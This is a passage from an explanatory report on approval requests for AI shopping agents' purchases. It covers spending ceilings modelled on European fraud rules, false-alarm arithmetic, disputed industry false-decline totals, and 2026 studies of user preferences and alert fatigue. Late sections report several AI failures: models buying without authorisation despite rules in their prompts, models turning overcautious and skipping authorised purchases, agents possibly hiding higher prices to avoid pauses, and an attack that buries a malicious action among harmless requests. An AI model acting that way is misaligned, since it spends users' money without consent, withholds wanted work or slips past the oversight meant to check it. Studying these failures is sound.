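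With a bad share of 1.6%, the ceiling would be $50. If a better agent halved that share to 0.8%, the ceiling would rise to $100 and the user would get 49 fewer false alarms a year. A fixed threshold set by the user would stay the same whether the agent improved or got worse.

If the wallet also paused every purchase below the ceiling from a new merchant, a $100 ceiling would produce about 51 false alarms a year instead of 30, assuming that amounts at new merchants follow the usual pattern. Letting a new merchant only raise the risk score, rather than pause the purchase by itself, would avoid most of these extra alarms.

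The wallet also needs a rule for whether bad purchases that the user refuses count toward the measured share. Suppose only completed purchases count, and the user spots and refuses every bad purchase that needs approval. With a $50 ceiling, the remaining bad purchases would make up about 0.48% of spending, so the ceiling would rise to $250. More bad purchases would then go through, raising the share to about 1.4%, and the ceiling would fall back to $50. Europe's rule of waiting two quarters before lowering the ceiling would slow these swings but not stop them. Counting refused purchases too would keep the measured share at 1.6% whatever the ceiling, because it would measure the agent alone, without the effect of the user's checks.

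### Whose record sets the ceiling

A rate pooled across a wallet's customers can hide serious problems for a few of them. Suppose 95% of customers have agents that waste 0.5% of their spending, while the other 5% have agents that waste 10%, perhaps because they shop for things that are easy to get wrong. If everyone spends the same amount, the pooled rate is just under 1%, and every customer gets a $100 ceiling. A customer in the 10% waste group who spends as much as the invented shopper would have about $1,270 of bad purchases a year.

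European providers have to pool their fraud rates this way. Nordea, a Finnish bank with branches in several countries, asked whether it could calculate a separate rate for each country. EBA's *Fraud rate calculation for TRA exemption* says that the rate must cover the whole legal entity, including its branches, while each subsidiary calculates its own. If two branches of equal size have rates of 0.03% and 0.09%, the bank's rate is 0.06% and both can exempt payments up to €250. If the second branch were a subsidiary, it could exempt payments only up to €100, although its customers would face the same risk.

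EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* also rules out separate fraud rates for different payment amounts. A provider with very little fraud on payments between €100 and €250 can't exempt them if fraud on other payments raises its overall rate above 0.06%.

Separate rates for each user would be fairer but would vary far too much from quarter to quarter. If the invented shopper's four bad purchases a year occur at random, there is a 37% chance of none in a given quarter. The agent would then have a bad share of zero and get the $250 ceiling. In a quarter with a single $90 mistake, the bad share would be about 2.8%, and the shopper would have to approve every purchase.

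A reasonable compromise is to pool purchases by agent version and type of task, so that mistakes in booking flights don't affect the ceiling for groceries. The wallet could also lower a user's ceiling for a few months after they report a bad purchase. In the European design, the pooled rate sets only the ceiling, so the risk score still gives each user some protection against purchases that look unusual.

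### Counting purchases nobody wanted

Unwanted purchases are harder to count than fraud, because a user may keep a mediocre $20 phone case or never realise the agent ignored part of the instruction. If users report only a third of bad purchases, a true rate of 0.9% is measured as 0.3%, and the ceiling is set at $250 instead of $100.

Counting every return as a bad purchase causes the opposite error. European fraud reporting has a similar problem with direct debits, which customers can generally reverse within eight weeks without giving a reason. Under the EBA's guidelines, providers should not automatically treat these refunds as fraud. Providers also don't have to investigate the reason, so the EBA and ECB note that some fraud may be missing from the statistics.

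A better method is to ask users about a random sample of purchases a few days after delivery. Users should see the original instruction next to what the agent bought and say whether they would have approved it. If 1% of 10,000 sampled purchases were bad, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 1% from 0.5%. A rate based on value would be less precise, because a few expensive mistakes could dominate it. Annoyed users may also be more likely to respond, so the wallet would need to follow up with some of the users who don't.

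The wallet company would have a reason to undercount, since a lower rate lets its agents buy more without interrupting anyone. The European standards require an audit of each provider's fraud calculation. Providers that use an exemption also assume liability for unauthorised payments, which gives them a financial reason to be careful. A wallet company could promise to refund bad purchases below the ceiling. Some users would then claim they never wanted a purchase they merely regret, but the saved instruction would help settle cases in which the agent bought the wrong item or exceeded a stated price.

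## False alarms: how many to expect and what they cost compared with fraud

Most approval requests will be false alarms, even with good triggers, because most purchases are fine.

Suppose the invented shopper makes 240 purchases a year and 1 in 200 is bad, about a third of the rate in the earlier examples. The wallet pauses purchases from new merchants (10% of wanted purchases) and purchases above $260 (1.8%), together about 12% of wanted purchases. Suppose these triggers also pause 80% of bad purchases.

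The agent then makes an average of 1.2 bad purchases a year, and the triggers pause 80% of them, or 0.96 a year. They also pause about 29 of the 239 wanted purchases, so about one pause in 31 is for a bad purchase. If bad purchases occur at random, there is a 38% chance that none of the pauses in a given year is for a bad purchase.

We can also calculate precision with odds. In the fraud-score example, we multiply the odds of fraud before an alert (1/199) by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate (80/12). The result is about 1 to 30, or one fraud caught for every 30 false alarms.

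| Share of purchases that are bad | Bad purchases paused a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.3% (1 request in 301) |
| 1 in 200 | 1.0 | 29 | 3.2% (1 in 31) |
| 1 in 20 | 9.6 | 27 | 26% (about 1 in 4) |

A user with a very reliable agent gets about as many false alarms as a user with an unreliable one.

Catching more bad purchases does little for precision. If the triggers caught all of them, precision would rise from 3.2% to 4.0%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate to 6% would raise precision to 6.3%. Narrower triggers could raise it further. If the agent paused only for purchases above $643 and purchases from new merchants that are also young or unrated, it would pause about 1.1% of wanted purchases. Even if these triggers caught only 40% of bad purchases, precision would be about 15%, with fewer than three false alarms a year.

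A fixed $100 threshold would pause about as many purchases as the original triggers. But if bad purchases cost about the same as wanted ones, only 1 request in 200 would be justified.

### False positives in card fraud detection

Banks also have to deal with false alarms. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues tested fraud models on data from BBVA, whose records covered about 900 million transactions over three years. They aimed to catch at least 89% of frauds with each model, then compared the false alarms.

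| System | Legitimate payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BBVA's system at the time | about 16% | 11.7% |
| New model using only the current payment | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| New model that also used the card's history | 2.96% | 41% |

Adding the card's history removed two thirds of the new model's false alarms, which is good evidence for using a baseline. But precision would be much lower in everyday use than in the test. Every card in the test had fraud on it at some point, so about 2.3% of the test payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in BBVA's full records. At that lower rate, about one in 245 of the best model's alerts would be fraud, a precision of about 0.4%, assuming it flagged legitimate payments equally often on other cards.

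More recent figures come from Mattei and Inhofe's 2023 survey of 200 midsize and large online merchants in the US and UK, published in *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (2024). They estimated that false declines averaged 1.51% of online sales, while fraud claims averaged 0.31%. Among merchants with annual sales below $1 billion, 74% had false-decline rates above 3%, compared with 19% of larger merchants.

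Merchants often don't know their own rate. Only 12% thought it was 3% or higher, but Mattei and Inhofe calculated from the merchants' data that 44% had rates above 3%.

False declines are hard to count because a merchant rarely finds out whether an order it declined was legitimate. Among US merchants that track them, 35% look for customers who try again and succeed, and 28% rely on customers contacting them. Both methods miss customers who leave without doing either. Another 16% deliberately accept some suspicious orders and wait to see whether the cardholder disputes them. This is the best of the three methods, although it counts undisputed fraud as legitimate orders.

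Companies also use "false positive rate" for different things. Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* uses the company's own data to put the share of declined orders that were legitimate at 66%, which means a precision of 34%. This figure doesn't measure how many customers had an order declined. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) repeats PayPal's claim of a false positive rate below 5% without defining it. If PayPal means that fewer than 5% of legitimate payments are flagged, precision could be as low as 2% when 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If it means that fewer than 5% of flagged payments are legitimate, precision is above 95%.

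The trend in false positives and fraud is unclear. Merchant Risk Council (2026) surveyed 1,278 merchant professionals in 37 countries, and two articles report the results differently. *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric*, from the survey's co-sponsor Visa Acceptance Solutions, concludes that false positives are still rising while fraud falls. Payments Industry Intelligence's *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity* reports that false positives may be increasing and that fraud by order rose from 3.0% to 3.5%.

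### Where the industry totals come from

People in the payments industry often claim that false declines cost many times more than fraud. Two studies that reported large totals did much to spread this claim, and companies that sell fraud screening paid for both.

The first total, $118 billion of false declines in the US in 2014, comes from Marchini and Van Dyke's *Overcoming False Positives* (Javelin, 2015), which Riskified sponsored. They surveyed 3,200 consumers online and combined the answers with Javelin's estimates of the retail market. They therefore counted a payment as a false decline if the cardholder remembered it being refused on suspicion of fraud. The total is the value of all these payments, including those for purchases that people then completed with another card.

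The total also looks too high for the survey behind it. Javelin estimated that 33 million cardholders had 127 million payments declined, so the total works out to about $930 per payment and $3,560 per person. But about 60% of these cardholders reported less than $250 of declined payments for the whole year. For the overall average to be $3,560, the other 40% would have had to average about $8,700 in declined payments.

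Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* found that false declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017, compared with 15% in the 2014 survey. Banks may have improved quickly, the two surveys may have measured different things, or both may be true.

ClearSale's *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud* gives the second total, a 2021 forecast of $443 billion for false declines, alongside a forecast of $6.4 billion for online fraud. ClearSale sponsored the research, for which Aite Group (2019) surveyed executives at 100 US online merchants with annual revenue between $100 million and $1 billion.

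If the $443 billion referred to US online sales, it would have been 46% of them. Experian's *The E-Commerce Fraud Enigma* (2024) cites a later estimate by the same research firm, by then called Aite-Novarica, that false declines were 1.16% of US online sales in 2021, or about $11 billion.

The forecast may have covered all US card payments. In a survey report with Aite, iovation (2017), which sells fraud prevention software, put falsely declined card payments at $264 billion for 2016 and forecast $331 billion for 2018. Growth at the same pace would give about $465 billion for 2021. If the forecast did cover all card payments, ClearSale compared false declines across all of them with fraud on online ones only.

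### Did the sales go elsewhere?

After a false decline, the customer may buy the same thing from another shop or not buy it at all. Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), a study for the payment company Checkout.com, estimated that false declines cost online merchants $20.3 billion in 2019. Of this, $12.7 billion (63%) went to competitors, and customers never spent the other $7.6 billion. FF News' *Businesses will risk recovery unless $20 billion online payments hole is plugged* reports that the study surveyed 5,000 consumers and 1,500 merchants in the US, UK, France and Germany, and that the US accounted for $15 billion of the total.

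The 63% matters for an agent's wallet because when a sale moves to a competitor, the first merchant loses the whole sale but the user may lose almost nothing. Industry totals are therefore a poor guide to how much users lose from false alarms.

*Checkout.com research finds US businesses lag behind in payment performance* (2023), an update with the same research firm, put the four-country total at $50.7 billion for 2022, including $42.4 billion in the US. The firm's lead econometrician attributed only a third of the increase to the growth of online shopping. PYMNTS, working with the payment company Nuvei, estimated that nearly $160 billion of US sales were at risk in 2023 and expected that merchants would permanently lose more than $80 billion of that. Its estimate of US sales at risk is higher than Mattei and Inhofe's estimate of $151 billion for the whole world that year.

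The table compares the US estimates with card fraud losses from the Nilson Report, a trade publication that tracks the card industry.

| Source of the false-decline estimate | Year | False declines | US card fraud | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin, all retail | 2014 | $118 billion | $7.8 billion | 15 |
| FF News, on the Oxford Economics study, online | 2019 | $15 billion | $9.6 billion | 1.6 |
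| Experian, on the Aite-Novarica study, online | 2021 | $11 billion | $11.9 billion | 0.9 |
| Checkout.com and Oxford Economics, online | 2022 | $42.4 billion | $13.6 billion | 3.1 |
| PYMNTS and Nuvei | 2023 | $160 billion | $14.3 billion | 11 |

The 2014 fraud figure comes from Mual's *US accounted for 48 percent of losses on card fraud* (2015), the 2019 figure from Payments Dive, and the 2021 figure from Crowdfund Insider's *Debit* (2022). The last two are in the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* (2024). They include fraud in shops and at cash machines, so the ratios for online sales would be higher if the fraud column covered only online fraud.

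The fraud estimates are much more consistent than the false-decline estimates. Gerdes, Greene and Liu surveyed card networks for the Federal Reserve and found $7.1 billion of card fraud in 2015, close to Nilson's figure for 2014 (*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). They counted only unauthorised payments that went through, including some the victims later recovered.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that companies decline too many payments, because fraud losses include only the fraud that controls failed to stop. If merchants stopped declining suspicious orders, fraud would rise. A proper comparison would weigh the false declines a control causes against the fraud it prevents.

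A false decline costs a shop the profit on the sale, while fraud can cost it the goods. Suppose a shop keeps 20% of each sale as profit. By Mattei and Inhofe's averages, every $100 of online sales comes with $1.51 of false declines and 31 cents of fraud. The false declines cost the shop about 30 cents in lost profit. The fraud costs it about 25 cents in goods, plus any dispute fees, if it bears the whole loss. So although false declines are almost five times as large as fraud when measured in sales, the two cost this shop similar amounts.

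### What customers do after a false decline

In Javelin's survey, 32% of cardholders who had a payment declined said they stopped shopping at that merchant, 26% said they bought less there, and 42% said it made no difference. Surveys that asked people what they would do found similar results. More than 42% of the nearly 1,100 consumers in the iovation survey said a false decline would motivate them to leave their bank, and 45% in the 2022 Checkout.com research said they wouldn't retry the payment. People may threaten to leave more often than they leave.

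Card records are better evidence. According to American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, the payment processor Fiserv found that the number of active cards fell 20% among those with two or more false declines. Monthly spending on these cards fell 15% over six months, compared with cards that had no false declines.

But cards with two or more false declines had higher spending to begin with, averaging $2,100 a month compared with about $850 for cards with none. People who are furnishing a house or travelling spend more for a while, which makes declines more likely, and then go back to normal. Some of the 15% drop could have happened without any declines.

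FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* found that the top-spending fifth of accounts had about 75% of falsely declined payments by value. That is only slightly more than their 70% share of all spending.

Missed fraud also drives customers away, a loss that fraud totals leave out. According to the University of Notre Dame, Kanuri studied 422,953 customers of a large US bank and found that fraud victims lost trust and closed their accounts when the bank couldn't tell them who was responsible. A user whose agent makes a bad purchase might similarly stop using the agent.

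### When asking is worth it

A wallet should ask the user when the expected saving is greater than the cost of asking:

p × L × c > k

Suppose p is the chance that a purchase is bad, L is the loss if a bad purchase goes through, c is the chance that the user catches it when asked, and k is the cost of asking. If the wallet doesn't ask, the expected cost is pL. If it asks, the expected cost is k + p(1 − c)L, because the user still misses some bad purchases. Asking is cheaper when pcL is greater than k.

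With the 3.2% precision from the first example, a loss of $80 and a 70% chance that the user catches the mistake, asking is worthwhile if it costs less than about $1.80. If the user values their time at $20 an hour and answers in a minute, the request costs 33 cents, so the wallet should ask. If they spend ten minutes investigating an unfamiliar shop, it costs $3.33 and isn't worth it. The break-even cost drops to 19 cents if bad purchases are ten times rarer and rises to about $14.50 if they are ten times more common. It also drops if frequent requests make the user less careful.

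The loss from a mistaken purchase can be smaller or larger than the price. If the agent orders the wrong $140 headphones from a shop with free returns, the user may lose only the time it takes to mail them back. The $1 delivery trial in the earlier grocery example costs far more than $1.

The rule works best when the wallet applies it to each purchase rather than to the average purchase. Suppose asking costs $1 and the user catches 70% of bad purchases. The wallet should ask about a $900 laptop with a 1% chance of being bad, because the expected saving is $6.30, but not about a $12 phone case with a 10% chance, because the expected saving is only 84 cents.

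Wedge and colleagues tested multiplying each payment's fraud probability by its amount before applying the cut-off. False positives rose from 53,592 to 133,254, but the cost of missed fraud dropped from about €639,000 to €72,000. The total cost fell from €678,000 to €255,000, compared with €445,000 for BBVA's own system.

That result depends on a very low cost for each false positive. The researchers assumed that half of the falsely declined sales wouldn't go through on the bank's card, and that the bank lost only its 1.75% fee on those. A false decline of €100 therefore cost the bank 88 cents on average. A merchant that lost the sale, or a customer who missed a flight, would face a much higher cost and choose a cut-off that declines fewer sales.

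If every purchase is equally likely to be bad, the rule produces a fixed threshold. For example, if 1 in 200 purchases is bad, asking costs $1 and the user catches 70% of bad purchases, the wallet should ask about any purchase on which the user could lose more than about $286. Triggers improve on this threshold only if they identify purchases that are more likely to be bad.

If the invented shopper's bad purchases are priced like other purchases and the user loses the full price, a $100 threshold would save about $20 a year, and the triggers that catch 80% of bad purchases would save about $35. Both would produce about 30 requests. The triggers' requests are more than six times as likely to be justified, but the triggers save less than twice as much money because the threshold catches the most expensive mistakes. If each request costs $1, the triggers have a net gain of about $6 and the threshold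 has a net loss of about $11. At 33 cents per request, both save more than they cost.

### Why a request costs less than a refusal

After a false alarm, the user can approve the purchase and still get the item, whereas a false decline means they have to find another card or another shop, or go without.

The wallet should refuse a purchase outright only if the expected loss from allowing it exceeds the expected cost of blocking a purchase the user wanted. With a 3.2% chance of fraud and an $80 loss, refusing is better only if losing a wanted purchase costs the user less than about $2.70. Most people would probably pay more than that to avoid starting again.

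*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) shows how many sales a second check can save. In the paper's experiment, a large international app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious over three months and asked the customers to verify their payment method with a tool called Daredevil. The tool passed 7,612 payments (61%), and cardholders later disputed only 12 of those. Refusing every flagged payment would have blocked about 7,600 apparently legitimate ones to stop those 12. The full number of false declines is unknown because the app's operator didn't share how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were legitimate.

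Customers seem fairly willing to answer such checks. Nearly 60% of respondents to the iovation survey accepted an extra identity check when the bank suspected fraud. However, an approval request takes more thought, because the user has to decide whether they want the item.

A request can still cost as much as a refusal if the user doesn't see it in time. If 2% of requests for wanted purchases lapse and each lapse costs the user $10, the average cost of asking rises by about 19 cents. For concert tickets that sell out within minutes, both the lapse rate and the loss per lapse could be far higher.

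### Losses an agent can hide

A person usually notices when their card is declined, but an agent may buy the item elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* points out that the agent may also give up or change what it buys, and the user may never learn why. If the first shop declines the payment for $140 headphones and the agent buys them elsewhere for $155, the user pays $15 more but sees only a successful order.

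The first shop may not notice either. Chargebacks911, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, argues that when a merchant declines an agent's valid purchase, it loses revenue but has no dispute to investigate (Rolfe, *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention*). Agents might also learn to avoid shops that often decline them.

AI agents make false declines even harder to count. The most common method among US merchants is to look for a successful second attempt, which doesn't work if the agent tries again at another shop. An agent could also inflate the total by retrying automatically. If a shop declines the same $140 order three times, a simple count records $420 of false declines when only one sale was at stake.

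Pausing purchases at unfamiliar shops for approval might lead an agent to choose a familiar shop that charges $20 more. The wallet would then record fewer false alarms, but the user would pay more. To detect this, the wallet could save the offers the agent considered, along with every decline and retry, and compare the final purchase with the best offer the agent passed up.

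## What people want to be asked about and what they do when asked

An approval request protects the user only if it arrives for the right purchases and the user reads it before answering. Researchers began testing both conditions with AI agents in 2026. Older experiments with alarms show how people respond when most warnings are false.

### Where people draw the line

In a survey of 25,590 people, 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase alone. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites this survey and examines what a person's answer depends on.

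The researchers built 270 cases from real reviews of clothing and hotels. In the most favourable version of each case, the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the shopper's known concern (such as whether a shoe is wide enough), the shop accepted returns, the price was well below the shopper's limit, and there was plenty of stock. The researchers then changed one factor at a time, or sometimes two. Fifteen annotators played the shopper and chose how far the agent could go: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

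Even in the favourable version, annotators withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements, refusing in four and choosing "confirm first" in 33. A pause on such a purchase counts as a false alarm, yet annotators wanted one in about half the judgements. Some users may therefore mind false alarms less than the usual calculations imply. However, choosing "confirm first" on a card takes an annotator no effort, while a real request interrupts someone's day.

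The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was about 0.25. When the item was a final sale, nearly all of them wanted to confirm, and two annotators gave the same answer 71% of the time. That fell to 39% when the price changed and 34% when the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste. A wallet could reasonably pause final sales for everyone, but a rule about amounts needs to vary by person.

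The answers also depended on the kind of purchase. Annotators allowed automatic purchase in 50% of judgements about hotels and 25% of those about clothing.

### How models treated prices and sellers

Shimizu and colleagues gave similar cases to sixteen language models, not including Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. When the instruction left the models free to buy, they went ahead 91% to 99% of the time, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the shopper's limit. At 120% of the limit, they went ahead only 0.4% of the time. The models treated the limit as a cap and mostly ignored price below it, so a developer who wants an anomaly trigger has to build one. More cautious instructions made the models hold back somewhat as the price approached the limit.

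How often the models went ahead with an unrated seller varied widely. When everything else was favourable, Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead, the two Gemini 2.5 models did so 23% and 27% of the time, and the least cautious models did so 93% to 100% of the time.

In another case, an unrated seller offered an unexplained discount to 12% of the limit. The more careful models refused under every instruction, while the others became more willing to buy as the instruction gave them more freedom. Models readily bought at the same price when a familiar seller explained it as an end-of-season clearance, so the discount alone didn't explain the refusals. People refused the suspicious bargain in 24 judgements, wanted to confirm it in 23 and allowed automatic purchase in 15. The models almost always bought or declined without asking.

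The models still went ahead 89% of the time when the match to the shopper's taste was poor. Neither a new-merchant trigger nor an amount trigger would catch that mistake if the shop was familiar and the price was ordinary.

The researchers also tested a check that needs no spending history. Before each purchase, a second, cheaper model read the shopper's known concern and the product information, and requested confirmation if the information didn't settle the concern. Under the most permissive instruction, this produced 181 requests across all the models, compared with 657 if every purchase required confirmation. The check stopped every purchase the models attempted on weak evidence, while relying on the buying model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60%.

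The test of this check was easy, though, because the researchers wrote the product information so that it clearly did or didn't address the concern. Real product pages are messier. The check also doesn't catch a suspicious seller whose description is complete.

### Rules that say "ask"

A wallet could use rules written by its users instead of a trigger. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or buying a $25 lounge pass.

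One group approved or refused each action. A model handled eight harmless actions for another group and referred the other ten to the user. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Requests per person | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
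| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules group and the model-based group was 14.5 points, but it wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap between the rules and approve-everything groups was similar among the first 94 participants, at 25.0 points.

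People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules about money, so they decided little in advance. Of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the user approved them when the agent asked.

For the two optional purchases, the difference was large:

| Purchase | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
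| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Selection could explain some of this, since people who chose "never" for spending didn't see these requests. But even if all four people without an "ask" rule for money would have refused, the approval rate would still have been 19 of 35, or 54%. Yan's experiment can't explain the rest. Perhaps people who had already written a rule felt they had dealt with the risk.

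It is also unclear how many of these approvals were mistakes. These people saw an accurate description, and someone may decide that $12 of insurance is a good idea. But people also reversed their own earlier answers. In 56 cases, someone received a request for a kind of action that they had said before the task the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

The rule for when to ask depends on how often users catch a bad purchase, which was assumed to be 70% in the earlier example. People who saw every action refused the insurance and the lounge pass about two thirds of the time, close to the assumed rate. People with "ask" rules refused them 39% of the time. At that rate, asking in the earlier example is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $1.00, instead of $1.80.

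People with "ask" rules took about nine seconds to answer each request, which is five cents of their time at $20 an hour. But no real money was at stake, and people might take longer when spending their own. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so a wallet company can't judge its approval requests by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Learning one person's line

If people rarely commit to firm rules, a wallet could try to learn from their choices when to pause. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each annotator's answers. After 30 to 40 answers, it predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%, ranging from 61% to 93%. Always guessing each person's most common answer would have been right about 68% of the time, so the gain is useful but modest.

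In a related test, models fitted to an annotator's own answers were right 55% to 93% of the time, compared with 30% to 68% for models fitted to everyone else's answers.

The invented shopper makes 20 purchases a month, so a wallet that asked about all of them would have 30 to 40 answers within two months. If it asked only when the merchant was new or the amount exceeded $260, collecting that many would take more than a year, and the answers would cover only unusual purchases. The wallet might also have to start again for each kind of purchase. For the one annotator who judged all 270 cases, a model fitted to clothing purchases and tested on hotels, or the reverse, was right only 31% to 32% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. Someone who books two hotels a year would then supply too few examples.

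These results show that an annotator's answers follow a pattern, but they don't show that the pattern matches how the annotator shops. The annotators judged purchases for invented profiles. They came from the researchers' professional network and included two of the authors. None of them judged the same case twice, so it's unclear how stable their answers are.

Real approvals are harder to learn from. If a user approves $140 headphones, the approval shows that the user wanted them, but not whether the user wanted to be asked. The wallet could occasionally add that question.

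People may also approve requests because they are tired. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. If a wallet treated those clicks as preferences, it would ask less and less because the user had stopped paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. A wallet could give less weight to approvals that fit this pattern.

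Yan recommends a safer way to learn, in which the system detects a pattern and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After several approved orders from one grocer, for example, the wallet could offer to let the agent spend up to $60 there without asking. New merchants would still trigger a pause. The user knows what they are agreeing to, and the wallet doesn't have to infer their preferences from a few dozen clicks.

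The wallet should enforce the resulting rule in code, because models can still make unauthorised purchases when the rule is in their prompts. When Shimizu and colleagues put each annotator's learned rules into the models' prompts, the rate of purchases the annotator hadn't authorised fell by an average of 35 percentage points. The models still bought in 11% to 48% of the cases where they should have asked or refused. They also became too cautious, failing to make 36% of authorised purchases, up from 15%.

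### When most alarms are false

With the triggers in the earlier example, only about one request in 31 concerns a bad purchase. Psychologists have studied how people respond to alarms that are often wrong, although not ones that are wrong that often.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm warned of faulty containers while participants did other work. It always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true (the precision) from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

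In the first experiment, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true. They responded to almost all alarms when 70% or more were true, but to only about 16% when 10% were true. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of them, and another 16 responded to some and ignored others.

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) reports an earlier experiment with 138 students that found more of this mixed behaviour. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, and the other 10% responded to all or none. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who matches that rate by responding to a random 25% of them makes the correct choice 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time, but it would miss every real problem.

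Manzey and colleagues then let people check each alarm against reliable data, which almost eliminated the problem. The table shows the results when only 10% of alarms were true.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| No way to check | People responded to about 16% of alarms |
| A check took about 8 seconds | Nobody ignored 90% or more; 98% of decisions were correct |
| A check took about 14 seconds | Most people still checked most alarms |
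| An 8-second check, with an extra task to do | 3 of 12 people ignored more than 90% |

People were willing to check alarms that were nearly always false, even when checking took almost twice as long, but they were less willing when they were busy. This suggests that giving the user something to check matters more than saving a few seconds, and that a wallet should hold requests for non-urgent purchases until the user isn't busy.

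Ignoring an alarm in the experiment let the faulty container through, but ignoring an approval request stops the purchase. The danger is instead that a user who expects another false alarm will approve the request without reading it.

Evidence from hospitals and clinics helps separate the effect of too many requests from that of boredom over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept a reminder, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders with a further 10% drop. But responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. The extra reminders may not have caused the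 lower acceptance, since clinicians who received more of them may also have had more complicated patients. Still, the findings support sending one request for a whole shopping list and not asking twice about the same shop.

### A simulation in which asking more was less safe

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens if a reviewer gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The system asked the reviewer about actions that scored above a chosen threshold and allowed the rest.

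The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching one is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the chance falls by two percentage points with each review after the 25th, reaching its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Dangerous actions run unchecked if the agent asks too rarely, and some arrive after the reviewer is exhausted if it asks too often.

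| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the formula for the simulated reviewer's fatigue without measuring it, and the main result follows from that formula. If the reviewer never tired, asking about everything would catch every dangerous action. The simulation shows that selective asking can be safer under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't establish how many requests from a wallet are too many.

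Turan's model also doesn't account for recovery between requests. A coding agent might ask for 100 approvals in an afternoon, but the invented shopper makes only 20 purchases in a month and would be fresh for most of them. In Yan's experiment, the people who got the most requests, 18 in about two minutes, blocked the most extra actions. This isn't the effect Turan modelled, although the groups differed in other ways too.

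Reviewer fatigue could matter more if an attacker can create requests. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, the tired simulated reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When it asked about 26%, the attack never succeeded at that volume. Both results depend on the same assumptions about fatigue.

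Some evidence suggests that people who receive too many approval requests turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, requests showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

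### What a request should show

The alarm experiments suggest that a request should let the user quickly check whether the pause matters, so it should give the reason for the pause and show the usual value beside the new one. The request "Approve $200 at FreshMart?" does neither. The examples below use the invented shopper, whose median grocery order is $25.

| Reason for the pause | What the request could say |
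|---|---|
| New merchant | You haven't bought from Harbour Audio before. Your last three electronics orders came from two other shops. |
| Unusual amount | This grocery order costs $200. Yours usually cost $18 to $35. |
| Changed cart | You approved $60. The total is now $61 and includes a new membership that renews at $39 a month. |

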